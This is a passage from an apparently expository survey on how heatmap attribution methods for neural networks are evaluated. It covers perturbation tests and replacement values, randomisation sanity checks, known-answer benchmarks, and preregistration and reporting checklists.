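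*Back to the Baseline* states two general results of this kind. One is that if the removed features of a linear model are replaced with zero, the gradient multiplied by the input scores best, along with methods that rank features the same way. These include integrated gradients with a zero baseline and occlusion with zeros. This result is correct, although the printed proof is missing a minus sign.

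The other result concerns a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. According to the paper, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best deletion scores, but the definition implies the opposite. The noise adds 0.5 to a feature on average, which changes the output by half the feature's weight. In the example, noise on a raises the output from 3.5 to 5.0, noise on b raises it to 4.5, and noise on both raises it to 6.0. The gradient's ranking scores 5.5 and the reverse ranking 5.25. Lower scores are better, so the gradient does worst. It would do best if the test subtracted the noise.

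The paper's experiments on photographs instead fill the removed pixels with noise. On a linear model, filling with noise favours ranking features by wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5), the same as integrated gradients with a mid-grey baseline. The paper's broader conclusion still holds despite the error, because the best ranking changes with the replacement value, as the table above shows.

### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

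Real networks show the same dependence. *Back to the Baseline* scored over 15 attribution methods by deletion on ResNet-50, using more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the choice of replacement value. The choices included zero, average and random colours, noise, shuffled pixels and pictures with scrambled frequencies.

Insertion gave a much steadier ranking across 11 replacement values and 14,000 explanations. The team attributed this steadiness to pictures unfamiliar to the network, which makes it a weaker reason to trust insertion. They measured how unfamiliar each partly replaced picture was by comparing the network's internal features for it with those for the nearest training picture. About 80% of the insertion score came from very unfamiliar pictures, while most of the deletion score came from fairly familiar ones.

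An insertion test begins with a picture made only of the replacement, which looks like nothing in the training data. The best-scoring methods restore a recognisable picture in the fewest steps. This task is much the same whatever the replacement, so the ranking can stay the same and, like a stable heatmap, still be wrong about which pixels mattered in the original photograph.

The team wanted a replacement that removes information while keeping the picture familiar. No existing replacement did both, and those that removed more information made the pictures less familiar. Some were not neutral, since ResNet-50 assigned classes with high confidence to pictures containing only the replacement.

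A generative model can fill the gap with realistic content, but that content may include the feature the test removed. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow and the test removes the snow, the generator will probably paint new snow, and it may add still more when the test removes the dog. The test would then find that the snow doesn't matter. A random map and a structured map can also score the same, because the generator can reconstruct the same content from the parts of the image that each leaves.

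The team proposes its own method, which searches for a picture that makes the network's last hidden layer output zero. The resulting pictures look very different from one network to the next, which fits the argument that what seems empty to a person may not be empty to a network. The method gave a better compromise between removing information and staying familiar. However, the search may not find the best such picture, and defining "no information" as an output of zero in one chosen layer is again a human choice.

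Combining the two tests did not help much. Earlier researchers had proposed subtracting deletion from insertion to get a more consistent ranking, but the team tested this with 10 replacement values and 12 methods and found that the ranking still changed. On a vision transformer, deletion was as unreliable as on ResNet-50, and insertion was less steady.

### Evidence that the replacement matters less

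Gevaert and colleagues reached the more reassuring conclusion that different versions of the same score give largely redundant information. On ImageNet, they compared scores computed with the average colour, blur and random noise as replacements. The correlations between these scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 for deletion and from 0.54 to 0.89 for insertion.

Part of the difference may come from their design. They removed at most 15% of the pixels, which keeps the pictures closer to real photographs, and they tried three replacements instead of 11. But their correlations also measure something else. They correlate scores across photographs and average over the attribution methods, so a high value means that the photographs keep roughly the same order. The order of the methods can still reverse, as in these invented deletion scores:

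| Photograph | Method A, average colour | Method A, blur | Method B, average colour | Method B, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

For each method, the scores under the two replacements correlate perfectly across photographs, yet A is better on every photograph with the average colour and B is better on every photograph with blur. Such correlations are common because a photograph that starts with a high class score will tend to have a high deletion score whichever replacement the researcher uses. The correlation is reassuring for someone who wants to know which photographs are easy to disrupt, but it doesn't show which method or setting to prefer.

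In the same study, different kinds of score also mostly agreed poorly with each other, and the rankings of methods varied between photographs and between datasets. DeepSHAP, which is based on DeepLIFT and takes more computation, beat DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet photographs by most of the scores, but lost to it on a majority of handwritten digits by almost all of them. Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend first deciding which replacement makes the most sense for the data where a method will be used, and then measuring each method on that data.

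### Making any method win

Wickstrøm and colleagues set out to show how far a researcher could push the result without doing anything that looks improper. They compared LRP, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP with a deletion test. On 1,000 handwritten digits, they got these scores, where lower is better:

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
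| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

The gradient ranks first and LRP last when the replacement is noise, but LRP ranks first when the replacement is blur. Both replacements are common, so a paper could report either column without attracting criticism.

They then varied three settings of the test: three sizes of step, three replacements (normal noise, uniform noise and blur) and whether to normalise the attribution scores beforehand. This gives 18 combinations, few enough to try them all. For each method, they searched for a combination that would make it look good in comparison with the other two. These are the results on 500 small chest X-rays:

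| Settings of the test | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The search can make any method score best. Wickstrøm and colleagues present it as a deliberate attack, but a well-meaning researcher could get the same effect by trying a second replacement after the first gave a surprising result. Researchers then have the same freedom in computing the score that Simmons and colleagues described for psychology experiments, although the score was supposed to remove that freedom.

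Localisation scores are the hardest to manipulate, since they have at most one setting. The trade-off is that they compare the map with human annotation.

### Ranking over all the settings

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the mean resilience rank. They rank the three methods in each of the 18 combinations from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), divide each rank by the number of methods, and average over the combinations. The result lies between 0 and 0.67. On the digits, LRP scored 0.22, KernelSHAP 0.37 and the gradient 0.41.

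The gradient had the worst mean rank on all four datasets, although it ranked first on three of them with the usual settings. A researcher who used one conventional test would therefore often have reached the opposite conclusion from one who averaged over all 18.

ImageNet seemed to be the one dataset where the manipulation failed. On 100 photographs, the gradient came first with the usual settings and in all three attempts to favour a particular method, though in one case the three scores were almost equal (74.21 for the gradient, 74.66 for KernelSHAP and 74.93 for LRP). Taken alone, this result doesn't seem to depend on the settings.

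The mean rank contradicts that reading. If the gradient had ranked first in every combination, its mean rank would be 0, but it was 0.41, the worst of the three. A mean that high is possible only if the gradient came first in at most 7 of the 18 combinations. So some settings reversed the order, and the search did not select them.

The likely reason is that the search compares the favoured method's score with the sum of its two rivals' scores, so the size of the scores can outweigh their order. When low scores are good, three equal scores of 100 give the favoured method an apparent advantage of 200 − 100 = 100, while a genuine win with 10 against 12 and 12 gives only 24 − 10 = 14. Resistance to this search is therefore poor evidence that a result is robust. Reporting how often each method wins would be better.

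The mean rank makes it much harder to get a preferred result by picking one test, but it takes 18 times as much computation as a single test for every method and dataset. Someone also has to choose which combinations to include, and adding several kinds of noise, for instance, would give noise more weight than blur. Some of the 18 combinations may also duplicate each other. The area under the curve depends only on the order of the pixels, so if the normalisation only shifts and rescales a map's scores, it leaves that order unchanged and there are only nine different tests.

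The ranks also depend on which methods are compared. Suppose A beats B in 10 of 18 combinations, so A has the better mean rank. We then add a method C that comes last whenever A beats B, but falls between them whenever B beats A. Before the division by three, A's mean rank becomes (8 × 2)/18 = 0.89, while B's stays at 10/18 = 0.56. B now wins overall, although neither method has changed. A developer could therefore promote a method by choosing its competitors.

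Averaging also can't remove a fault that all the tests share. All 18 combinations eventually replace the entire picture, so they all end with pictures unlike the training data. Wickstrøm and colleagues recognise this danger and mention stopping when the prediction changes, but point out that the stopping point would be one more setting to choose.

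## Tests with known answers and tests on randomised models

Perturbation tests have too many settings of their own to show which attribution settings are best. Two other kinds of test don't rely on replacing pixels. A randomisation test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the heatmap changes. A known-answer test uses a model or dataset built so that researchers know which features matter. Heatmaps that look convincing have failed both kinds of test. Randomisation tests can expose a method that ignores what the network learned, but they are a poor way to rank settings. Known-answer tests can rank settings, although a setting that does best on one artificial task may do badly on another.

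### Replacing the weights

The best-known randomisation tests come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues. The main one has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap with the trained network.
2. Replace the top layer's weights with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Continue down the network until every weight is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

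Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest as trained. The team ran both versions on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and on small networks that classify images of digits and clothing.

They also tested maps on a network trained with shuffled labels. It memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images while doing no better than guessing on new ones. If a method explains how images relate to labels, its maps for this network should differ from those for one trained on the correct labels.

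| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Map changes but still covers most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, outline of the object stays | Signs change, outline of the digit stays |

The maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even when the whole network was random.

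The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the maps display absolute or signed values. With absolute values, the maps still resembled the originals after several blocks of layers were randomised, and a bird was still recognisable. With signed values, the rank correlation with the originals fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

### Why an untrained network can draw outlines

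Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The maps looked strikingly similar to this output, and those from guided backpropagation were the closest match. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the maps were only somewhat similar and that the differences could reflect the model. That is a fair objection to the comparison alone, but there is stronger evidence in the fact that the maps didn't change when the model was changed.

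The paper explains the resemblance with a network of one convolutional layer. We can use a smaller version whose input is a row of eight pixels with values 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1. Each neuron takes two neighbouring pixels, a and b, and computes ReLU(−a + 2b), where the weights −1 and 2 are arbitrary. The output is the sum of the neurons' values.

On the flat stretches every neuron is active. The neuron that straddles the edge computes −5 + 2 = −3, so it is off. Away from the ends of the row, a pixel between two active neurons has a gradient of 2 from the neuron on its left plus −1 from the neuron on its right, or 1 in total. The two pixels at the edge get nothing from the neuron that is off, so the six middle pixels have gradients of 1, 1, 2, −1, 1, 1. Across these pixels, the untrained network's map is flat except at the edge.

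Methods that multiply by the input can also produce heatmaps that resemble the input when the model's weights are random, for a simpler reason. The gradient of a weighted sum with random weights is white noise, and multiplying it by the photograph gives a noisy copy of the photograph.

### Can a good method fail?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a randomisation test because of the images used. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. Random filters respond to its strokes, so faithful maps of a random network and a trained one could both highlight the digit. The method would then fail because the maps match, even though both are faithful. Many ImageNet photographs also have a single object in the centre.

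They therefore designed tasks in which training should change what the network relies on. In one, some of the digit images also contained a rectangle or an empty circle. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape, both to 99% accuracy. In another task, each image joined two small photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label.

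Guided backpropagation passed. It highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other. It also highlighted the espresso but not the baboon, whereas the random network's map covered both photographs. The evidence is example maps judged by eye, though here the judges knew what the maps should show. A few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the learned weights, but they don't show how often it depends on them.

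Sixt and colleagues can still be right that these maps ignore the last layer's weights. Training on the paired photographs probably changed earlier layers too, and the map can reflect those changes while ignoring the choice of class. A failure on ordinary photographs is also still a problem for anyone who works with them, because a map that would have looked the same before training can't show what the training changed.

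Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the model is randomised. Several of them helped to develop LRP, which ranks poorly by this measure. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the maps from guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP changed less than those from the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation and these versions of LRP clearly outperformed the other three methods in a perturbation test that replaced patches of the image with blur.

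The conflict doesn't show which test is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, which found that guided backpropagation seems to recover part of the photograph. In later work on modified gradients, Zheng and colleagues argued that the bright pixels in such a map drive many active neurons. The map could therefore do well in a perturbation test without being faithful. But Binder and colleagues have two arguments that don't depend on the perturbation results.

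One concerns noise. Structural similarity, a common way to compare the maps, includes this factor for each patch of maps A and B:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Unrelated maps have a covariance of about 0, so the factor is close to 0, the best possible result. A method that output fresh random numbers for every network would therefore score almost perfectly. Raw gradients also score better because they are partly noise. Anyone who set SmoothGrad's noise level by this score would probably choose no smoothing.

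The other argument is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no upper weights can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should show the lake as dark both before and after randomisation. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential. If one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size, and its total contribution is positive, random weights give the less active group a larger contribution at most about 3% of the time.

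Some networks also have connections that bypass the randomised layer. In ResNet-34, randomising one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should barely change.

These are good reasons to expect only a partial change. They don't justify a map that stays the same when every layer is random, as guided backpropagation's did, because no trained layers remain. Only Yona and Greenfeld's argument applies to that case. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check on whether the weights affect the map at all, but reject it as a way to rank the methods that pass.

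### Repairs, and what a pass is worth

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs, which also appear in a later paper by Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The "smooth" version uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise. The "efficient" version stops comparing maps for similarity. It randomises the whole network once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

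(complexity for the random network − complexity for the trained network) / complexity for the trained network

Entropy, one measure of complexity, is highest when all pixels have equal scores. If the trained network's map divides its score among four pixels as 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. An even division gives 1.39, a rise of 47%. *REPEAT* (2024), which applies the test to estimates of uncertainty, explains that a high positive value is desirable.

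This fixes the problem with noise. Maps made by a random number generator or an edge detector are about equally complex for both networks, so they score about 0. But the fix assumes that a trained network's map should be simpler than a randomised network's. A faithful map can be diffuse, as in the earlier beach example, so it could fail the test. Picking the setting with the highest score also favours concentrated maps, as Pahde and colleagues' complexity score did.

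*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of aerial and satellite images, uses the efficient version and also compares the maps for two classes. This combination seems sensible, because Sixt and colleagues found the problem with α1β0 by comparing classes, and the comparison doesn't require a random network.

Passing the randomisation test rules out a method that ignores the model's weights, but it doesn't show that the maps are correct. Suppose a method computed perfect maps and then shifted them all 50 pixels to the left. The shifted maps would change just as much when the weights changed, so they would pass despite being wrong about nearly every pixel. Some recent papers conclude too much from a pass. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists the test as a measure of fidelity, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes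 the low similarity of its maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". A pass also gives almost no help in choosing between two noise levels or two values of γ.

The same check is useful for sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features from a network's internal activity. People can judge an autoencoder's settings, such as the size of the dictionary, by how readable the features are. If an autoencoder trained on a random network gives equally readable features, readability can't show which setting is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that have produced plausible explanations of random networks.

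### Image grids with cells that cannot matter

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) built a test that the shifted maps would fail. They joined four photographs into a 2 × 2 grid and computed a map for the class shown in one cell. The score is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside that cell, so a map that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25.

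In an ordinary grid of this kind, the network processes the whole picture, and any cell can affect the output. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the network may use features of one dog as evidence for the other, and a map that correctly showed this would lose points. The team therefore also made disconnected grids. They passed each photograph through the network separately and gave it its own classifier, so nothing outside the cell could influence the result and any attribution there is certainly wrong. They also put the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

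Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method for each kind of grid on two networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. Because Grad-CAM averages gradients over all positions, it highlighted both copies of the repeated class, although only one could affect the output being explained. The gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients did almost perfectly on the disconnected grids, since the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly 0. On ordinary grids, the same methods placed positive scores outside the right cell nearly as often as inside it.

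The team then blurred the finished maps, using a setting that people might well choose by eye. On ordinary grids, a wider blur improved the score for integrated gradients, and with a blur 257 pixels wide on a 448-pixel image, the maps scored higher than Grad-CAM's. But on disconnected grids the score fell slightly, because the blur spilled over into cells that could not have influenced the output.

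Blurring can make a heatmap more accurate at the level of cells, as well as better looking. Suppose the correct cell contains scores of +5 and −4, and another cell contains +4 and −5. Only positive scores count, so the correct cell gets 5/9 of the total, or 56%. Blurring averages each pair, giving +0.5 and +0.5 in the correct cell and −0.5 and −0.5 in the other. The correct cell's share is now 100%, as it should be, because that cell raised the output overall and the other lowered it. However, the blurred heatmap no longer shows how much each pixel contributed.

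Blurring the heatmaps from gradient times input helped on VGG11, but not on ResNet18 or even on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation.

The choice of layer also matters. Users normally apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and integrated gradients to the pixels. When the team applied both to the last layer, the two methods did about equally well on ordinary grids.

As Rao and colleagues point out, the grids don't test how a method distributes attribution inside the right cell. A map that always lit up one arbitrary corner of that cell would get a perfect score. The disconnected grids can therefore show that a blur is too wide, but not which narrower blur is best.

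### Formulas as the answer key

A formula can supply a more detailed answer. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated three artificial tables, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. Only five or six of the features affected the class. The formula behind each table gives a "true" score for every feature in every row. Katakam's own method multiplies the input by a filtered gradient, which keeps only the directions that dominate the gradients across the training data. The table shows each method's average rank correlation with the true scores:

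| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

AGOP-IxG also gave the least score to the irrelevant features, for example 0.24 on the nonlinear table, against 0.41 for SHAP.

But the answer key describes the formula used to generate the labels, not what the network learned. Katakam added random errors to the class scores when generating the labels, and the networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training rows, so they must have memorised the errors, probably with help from the irrelevant features. A faithful method should then give those features some of the score, and a filter that removes that share could rank higher while being less faithful.

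The order of the methods changed on real data. Katakam replaced the top-ranked features with their averages, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy. AGOP-IxG came last of five on an income dataset and third on a credit-card one. LIME, which had been the worst on both nonlinear tables, came first on the credit-card one. But all five methods were within 0.01 of each other, and retraining tests a ranking averaged over all rows, not individual explanations. These results are therefore weak evidence that the artificial results were wrong, but they are a reason for caution about Katakam's suggestion that automated systems could use such benchmarks to select and tune attribution methods.

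*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* derives its known answers from the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simple chaotic flow. A small network learned to predict the system's state a quarter of a time unit ahead, with almost perfect accuracy (R² = 0.9999). The equations give the exact derivative of the future state with respect to the present one. The team put this derivative into the formulas for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which gave three reference explanations to compare with the network's.

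Each kind of method agreed best with its own reference. For gradient times input, integrated gradients and their relatives, the sizes of the scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other reference. The exception was α1β0, which had a correlation of 0.68 with gradient times input, compared with 0.95 for the epsilon and gamma rules, even though the team used α1β0 in only one layer. α1β0 discards negative contributions, so it is a bad fit for a system in which opposing forces balance.

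The reference describes the weather-like system, but the network may have learned something else. The plain gradient is the network's exact derivative, so any mismatch with the physical derivative must come from the network. Accurate forecasts don't rule this out, because in stable regions a network can forecast well with the wrong dynamics. The explanations matched their references poorly in those regions and best in the unstable region, where forecasts were worst.

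### Choosing a rule on planted answers

Researchers can choose settings more defensibly by using tasks with known answers. They build an artificial task that resembles the real one but has a planted answer, train the same kind of network on it, and find the setting that best recovers that answer. They then use that setting on the real data. Because they choose it before seeing the real heatmap, the heatmap's appearance can't influence the choice. If the heatmap then matches their expectations, the match counts as much as if they had made and examined only one heatmap.

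Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, did roughly this. Their networks process graphs, in which nodes stand for genes or proteins and links for interactions. They planted four kinds of signal in small graphs of 8 to 12 nodes and compared LRP rules by the share of the score, ignoring signs, that fell on the planted nodes:

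| Planted signal | Epsilon | Gamma | Alpha-beta | Positive contributions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| A hub and its neighbours | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| A connected module | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| A chain | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The low scores in the top row may be due to the network, which was right only 80% of the time on that task. In another experiment, where the network was always right, the epsilon rule put 0.65 of the score on the node. Even a faithful map shouldn't reach 1, because these networks apply the same weights to every node and can't completely exclude the background.

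Higgins and colleagues kept the epsilon rule for the rest of the study, although gamma scored slightly higher on every signal, mostly by 0.01 or 0.02. The choice makes little difference, but strictly following the procedure would have meant using gamma.

They then trained a network of the same design to tell breast tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, and compared methods by how strongly the scores concentrated around four known cancer genes. Integrated gradients and the epsilon rule had performed almost equally well on the planted signals (0.93 and 0.92 for the hub, 0.78 and 0.77 for the chain). On the cancer data, integrated gradients scored the genes' neighbourhoods 4.4 to 11.2 times as highly as the rest of the graph, while the epsilon rule scored them only 0.6 to 2.9 times as highly. When they searched for the best weighted combination of methods, LRP got a weight of 0.

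So a tie on the artificial task did not predict a tie on the real one. LRP may still have been no less faithful, because agreement with known cancer genes measures plausibility, and the classifier may separate tumours from normal tissue using other genes. The team also designed its final scoring formula after seeing how attributions were distributed around these four genes, then reported the improvement on the same four. The team applied only the epsilon rule to the cancer data, so the study can't show whether the best rule for the planted signals was also the best rule for that data.

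Other known-answer tests suggest that the best rule doesn't transfer between very different tasks. In the computer-generated scenes of CLEVR-XAI, α1β0 did best and using the epsilon rule everywhere gave very poor results. In the planted graphs, the epsilon rule did well and the positive-only rule, which is close to α1β0, came last on three of the four signals. Depth may explain the reversal, because the epsilon rule behaves much like gradient times input, which gets noisier in deeper networks. The CLEVR-XAI network had twelve layers, while the graph networks had three convolutional layers. A researcher who wants a setting to transfer should at least choose it on a test network that matches the real one in depth and design.

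Planting a signal in the real data would be a stricter check. The team could take the normal tissue samples, raise the activity of five connected genes in half of them, and train the same network to detect the change. Only the planted signal would be artificial, because the test would keep the real graph and the natural correlations between genes. Yona and Greenfeld also recommend partly artificial tasks for comparing methods.

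The researcher would still have to decide what kind of signal to plant, and the best method depends on that choice. When a single node was planted, the plain gradient ranked it first in all 20 test graphs, while integrated gradients and the epsilon rule each did so in 14. When a module was planted, the top-ranked node belonged to it in 20 graphs for integrated gradients but only 14 for the plain gradient. Someone who doesn't know whether the cancer classifier relies on one gene or a whole pathway can't tell which result to trust, and that is often what they wanted to learn from the heatmap. The choice of signal matters less when one setting does well on every plausible signal, as gamma did among the LRP rules, where it was within 0.01 of the best score in every row.

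## Fixing and reporting settings before the result is known

A researcher who selects a setting on an artificial task can still change it after seeing the real heatmap. Researchers in other sciences limit this freedom by publishing their plans in advance, hiding the conditions from the people who judge the results, or reporting every reasonable analysis. Interpretability researchers have started to do some of this, though mostly for explanations other than heatmaps. The procedures also have to cover how the model is trained, because equally accurate models can give different explanations under the same attribution settings.

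### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means publishing a time-stamped plan of a study's hypotheses, experiments and analysis before running it. The practice began with clinical trials and is now common in psychology and economics.

Much of the machine-learning literature on preregistration consists of proposals. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) suggest planning in two stages, one before training a model and one before testing it. The first stage fixes the question, the data, the measure of success and the rival methods. Machine-learning researchers tried this template on an example task, and several might otherwise have overestimated their model's accuracy. An earlier study led by Hofman, on predicting how widely social-media posts would spread, shows why the plan should include the measure of success. Predicting whether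 a post would get at least ten reposts gave an accuracy near 100%, while predicting the number of reposts gave an R² of about 0.35.

*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) proposes that a hypothesis should include the range of hyperparameters the researcher will search. If the right range can't be known in advance, the researcher can specify the tuning procedure instead. Either approach would work for heatmaps. For example, a researcher could commit in advance to trying noise levels of 5%, 10% and 20% and keeping the one that scores best on a planted signal.

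Some interpretability researchers have already preregistered their work. For *Explanation Multiplicity*, an August 2026 study of circuits, the author drafted two abstracts in advance so that neither outcome could be presented as a surprise. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of features in the language model Gemma, found the opposite of what it had predicted. That study fixed its decision rule in writing before anyone inspected the measurements, so readers have less reason to suspect that the analysis was steered.

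A plan also needs a failure criterion, and a vague one still lets researchers decide what counts as failure after seeing the results. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) tested a simulator of human physiology and planned to colour each of 48 test conditions green, yellow or red according to how many runs raised a "flag". Depending on how one reads the rule, 12, 38 or all 48 conditions turn red. A heatmap criterion such as "the map highlights the object" is at least as ambiguous.

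Even a precise criterion can be too easy to pass. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) predicted that two ways of finding the decisive step in an agent's work would usually disagree, and said that a disagreement rate below 20% would count as failure. The observed rate was 97.1%, but pure noise would give about the same rate, so the paper withdrew its claim that the prediction had been confirmed. A criterion for heatmaps therefore needs a control, such as the same measurement on an untrained network.

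Preregistration works better if failures still get published. In registered reports, reviewers assess the plan before any results exist. *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* (2019) cites a count of 127 such reports in biomedicine and psychology, of which 61% published negative results. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that the term "preregistration" is ambiguous, because it may or may not include this kind of review.

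### Separate images for tuning and reporting

Machine-learning researchers normally choose a model on one set of data and measure its accuracy on another, which they use only once. The same split works for explanation settings. Suppose ten noise levels are equally good, and the average score of each has an independent random error of 0.03. On average, the highest-scoring level will look about 0.046 better than it is, and it will lose this advantage on new images.

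Researchers sometimes choose the settings of explanation methods on different data from the data they use to report scores, but not consistently. Arras and colleagues used the same questions for both. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), which ran its experiments on artificial worlds, drew 45 worlds for calibration and removed the five that also appeared in a test set. With medical images, all the pictures of one patient should go into the same set, because near-copies in different sets would mean the sets were not independent.

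Testing settings on held-out images rules out luck, but it doesn't correct a bad criterion for choosing them. If a researcher prefers a black baseline because it gives cleaner maps, that baseline will give cleaner maps on the new images too.

### Judging maps blind

In a blind rating, people judge the maps without knowing which setting or network produced them. Medical researchers use blinding routinely, and Bhusal and colleagues had students rate maps blind. But their study included no untrained networks for comparison, so the ratings mainly showed which maps people liked.

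Mixing in maps from untrained networks would make the ratings much more informative. Suppose raters say that 90% of the maps from a trained network highlight the object. If they say the same about 30% of the maps from an untrained network, a map that looks right is evidence, by 3 to 1, that it came from the trained one. If they say it about 85%, the ratio is only 1.06 to 1, and looking right is almost no evidence of where the map came from. Mixing in these maps is still a suggestion, not an established practice.

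Blinding fails if something other than the map reveals the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found such cues in data for evaluating automatically written explanations of a network's features. In a preregistered follow-up, a cue based on position appeared again in 500 more features from the language model GPT-2, but not in Gemma. With heatmaps, a file name or a characteristic colour scale could reveal the answer.

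### Showing every defensible setting

A researcher who can't justify one setting over the others can report results for every defensible combination of settings. Steegen and colleagues proposed this approach in psychology and called it multiverse analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues' specification curve plots the results from smallest to largest and marks below each one the choices that produced it, so a reader can see whether a conclusion depends on, say, one baseline.

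Some interpretability researchers have reported results across many settings instead of choosing one. Wickstrøm and colleagues' mean resilience rank averages over 18 versions of a perturbation test. Pihlgren and Främling reported scores for every combination of components they tested, which showed that random sampling beat the default sampling method for SHAP.

The largest example here is *Explanation Multiplicity*, which searched for the circuit that GPT-2 uses to work out which person in a sentence receives something. It tried 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about its size and its place in the network. The most common statement, which described 41.1% of the circuits, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common, which described 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. Two randomly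 chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Fixing the evaluation metric lowered this to 59.4%, while fixing the random seed lowered it only to 73.1%, so a standard metric would reduce the disagreement far more than a standard seed.

The percentages depend on which circuits went into the pool, so they are not probabilities that a statement is true. The size threshold discarded 13 of the 3,960 combinations that used one metric but 3,083 of those that used another. As a result, one of the four metrics supplied 52% of the circuits. Pooling also made the circuits look less consistent than random ones (73% disagreement against 68%), although they were more consistent among circuits of equal size (27% against 42%).

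### What a checklist would have revealed

Sarpong and Commey's survey of July 2026 ends with a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution methods. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The right-hand column applies it to the settings behind typical maps from LRP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad:

| Item | What to report | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training data and the output explained | Whether the map explains a raw class score or a probability |
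| R2 | Features and display | Absolute values, capping, later smoothing |
| R3 | Baseline | The black image in integrated gradients |
| R4 | Meaning of an absent feature, or distribution of perturbations | SmoothGrad's noise level, if the authors count it as a perturbation |
| R5 | Path or sampling design | The straight path and the number of steps |
| R6 | Mathematical properties | That the epsilon rule loses some of the score |
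| R7 | Samples, seeds and approximation error | SmoothGrad's 50 samples |
| R8 | Randomisation test | Maps that hardly depend on the weights |
| R9 | A faithfulness score and a stability score | Little, unless the authors also give the test's settings |
| R10 | Known failure modes | That the map depends on the baseline |

The checklist works best for integrated gradients. It has no item for LRP's propagation rule, although the survey lists such rules among the five choices that define a method. The rule appears only in an appendix, as something to report for methods of this type. R6 wouldn't reveal it either, since α1β0 and α2β1 both conserve the score. The same appendix groups SmoothGrad with LRP and does not list R4 as essential for that group, so an author could report 50 samples under R7 and never mention the noise level. R9 has a similar gap. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) lists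 what has to stay fixed for perturbation scores to be comparable, including the images, the target class, the replacement value and the steps of the curve.

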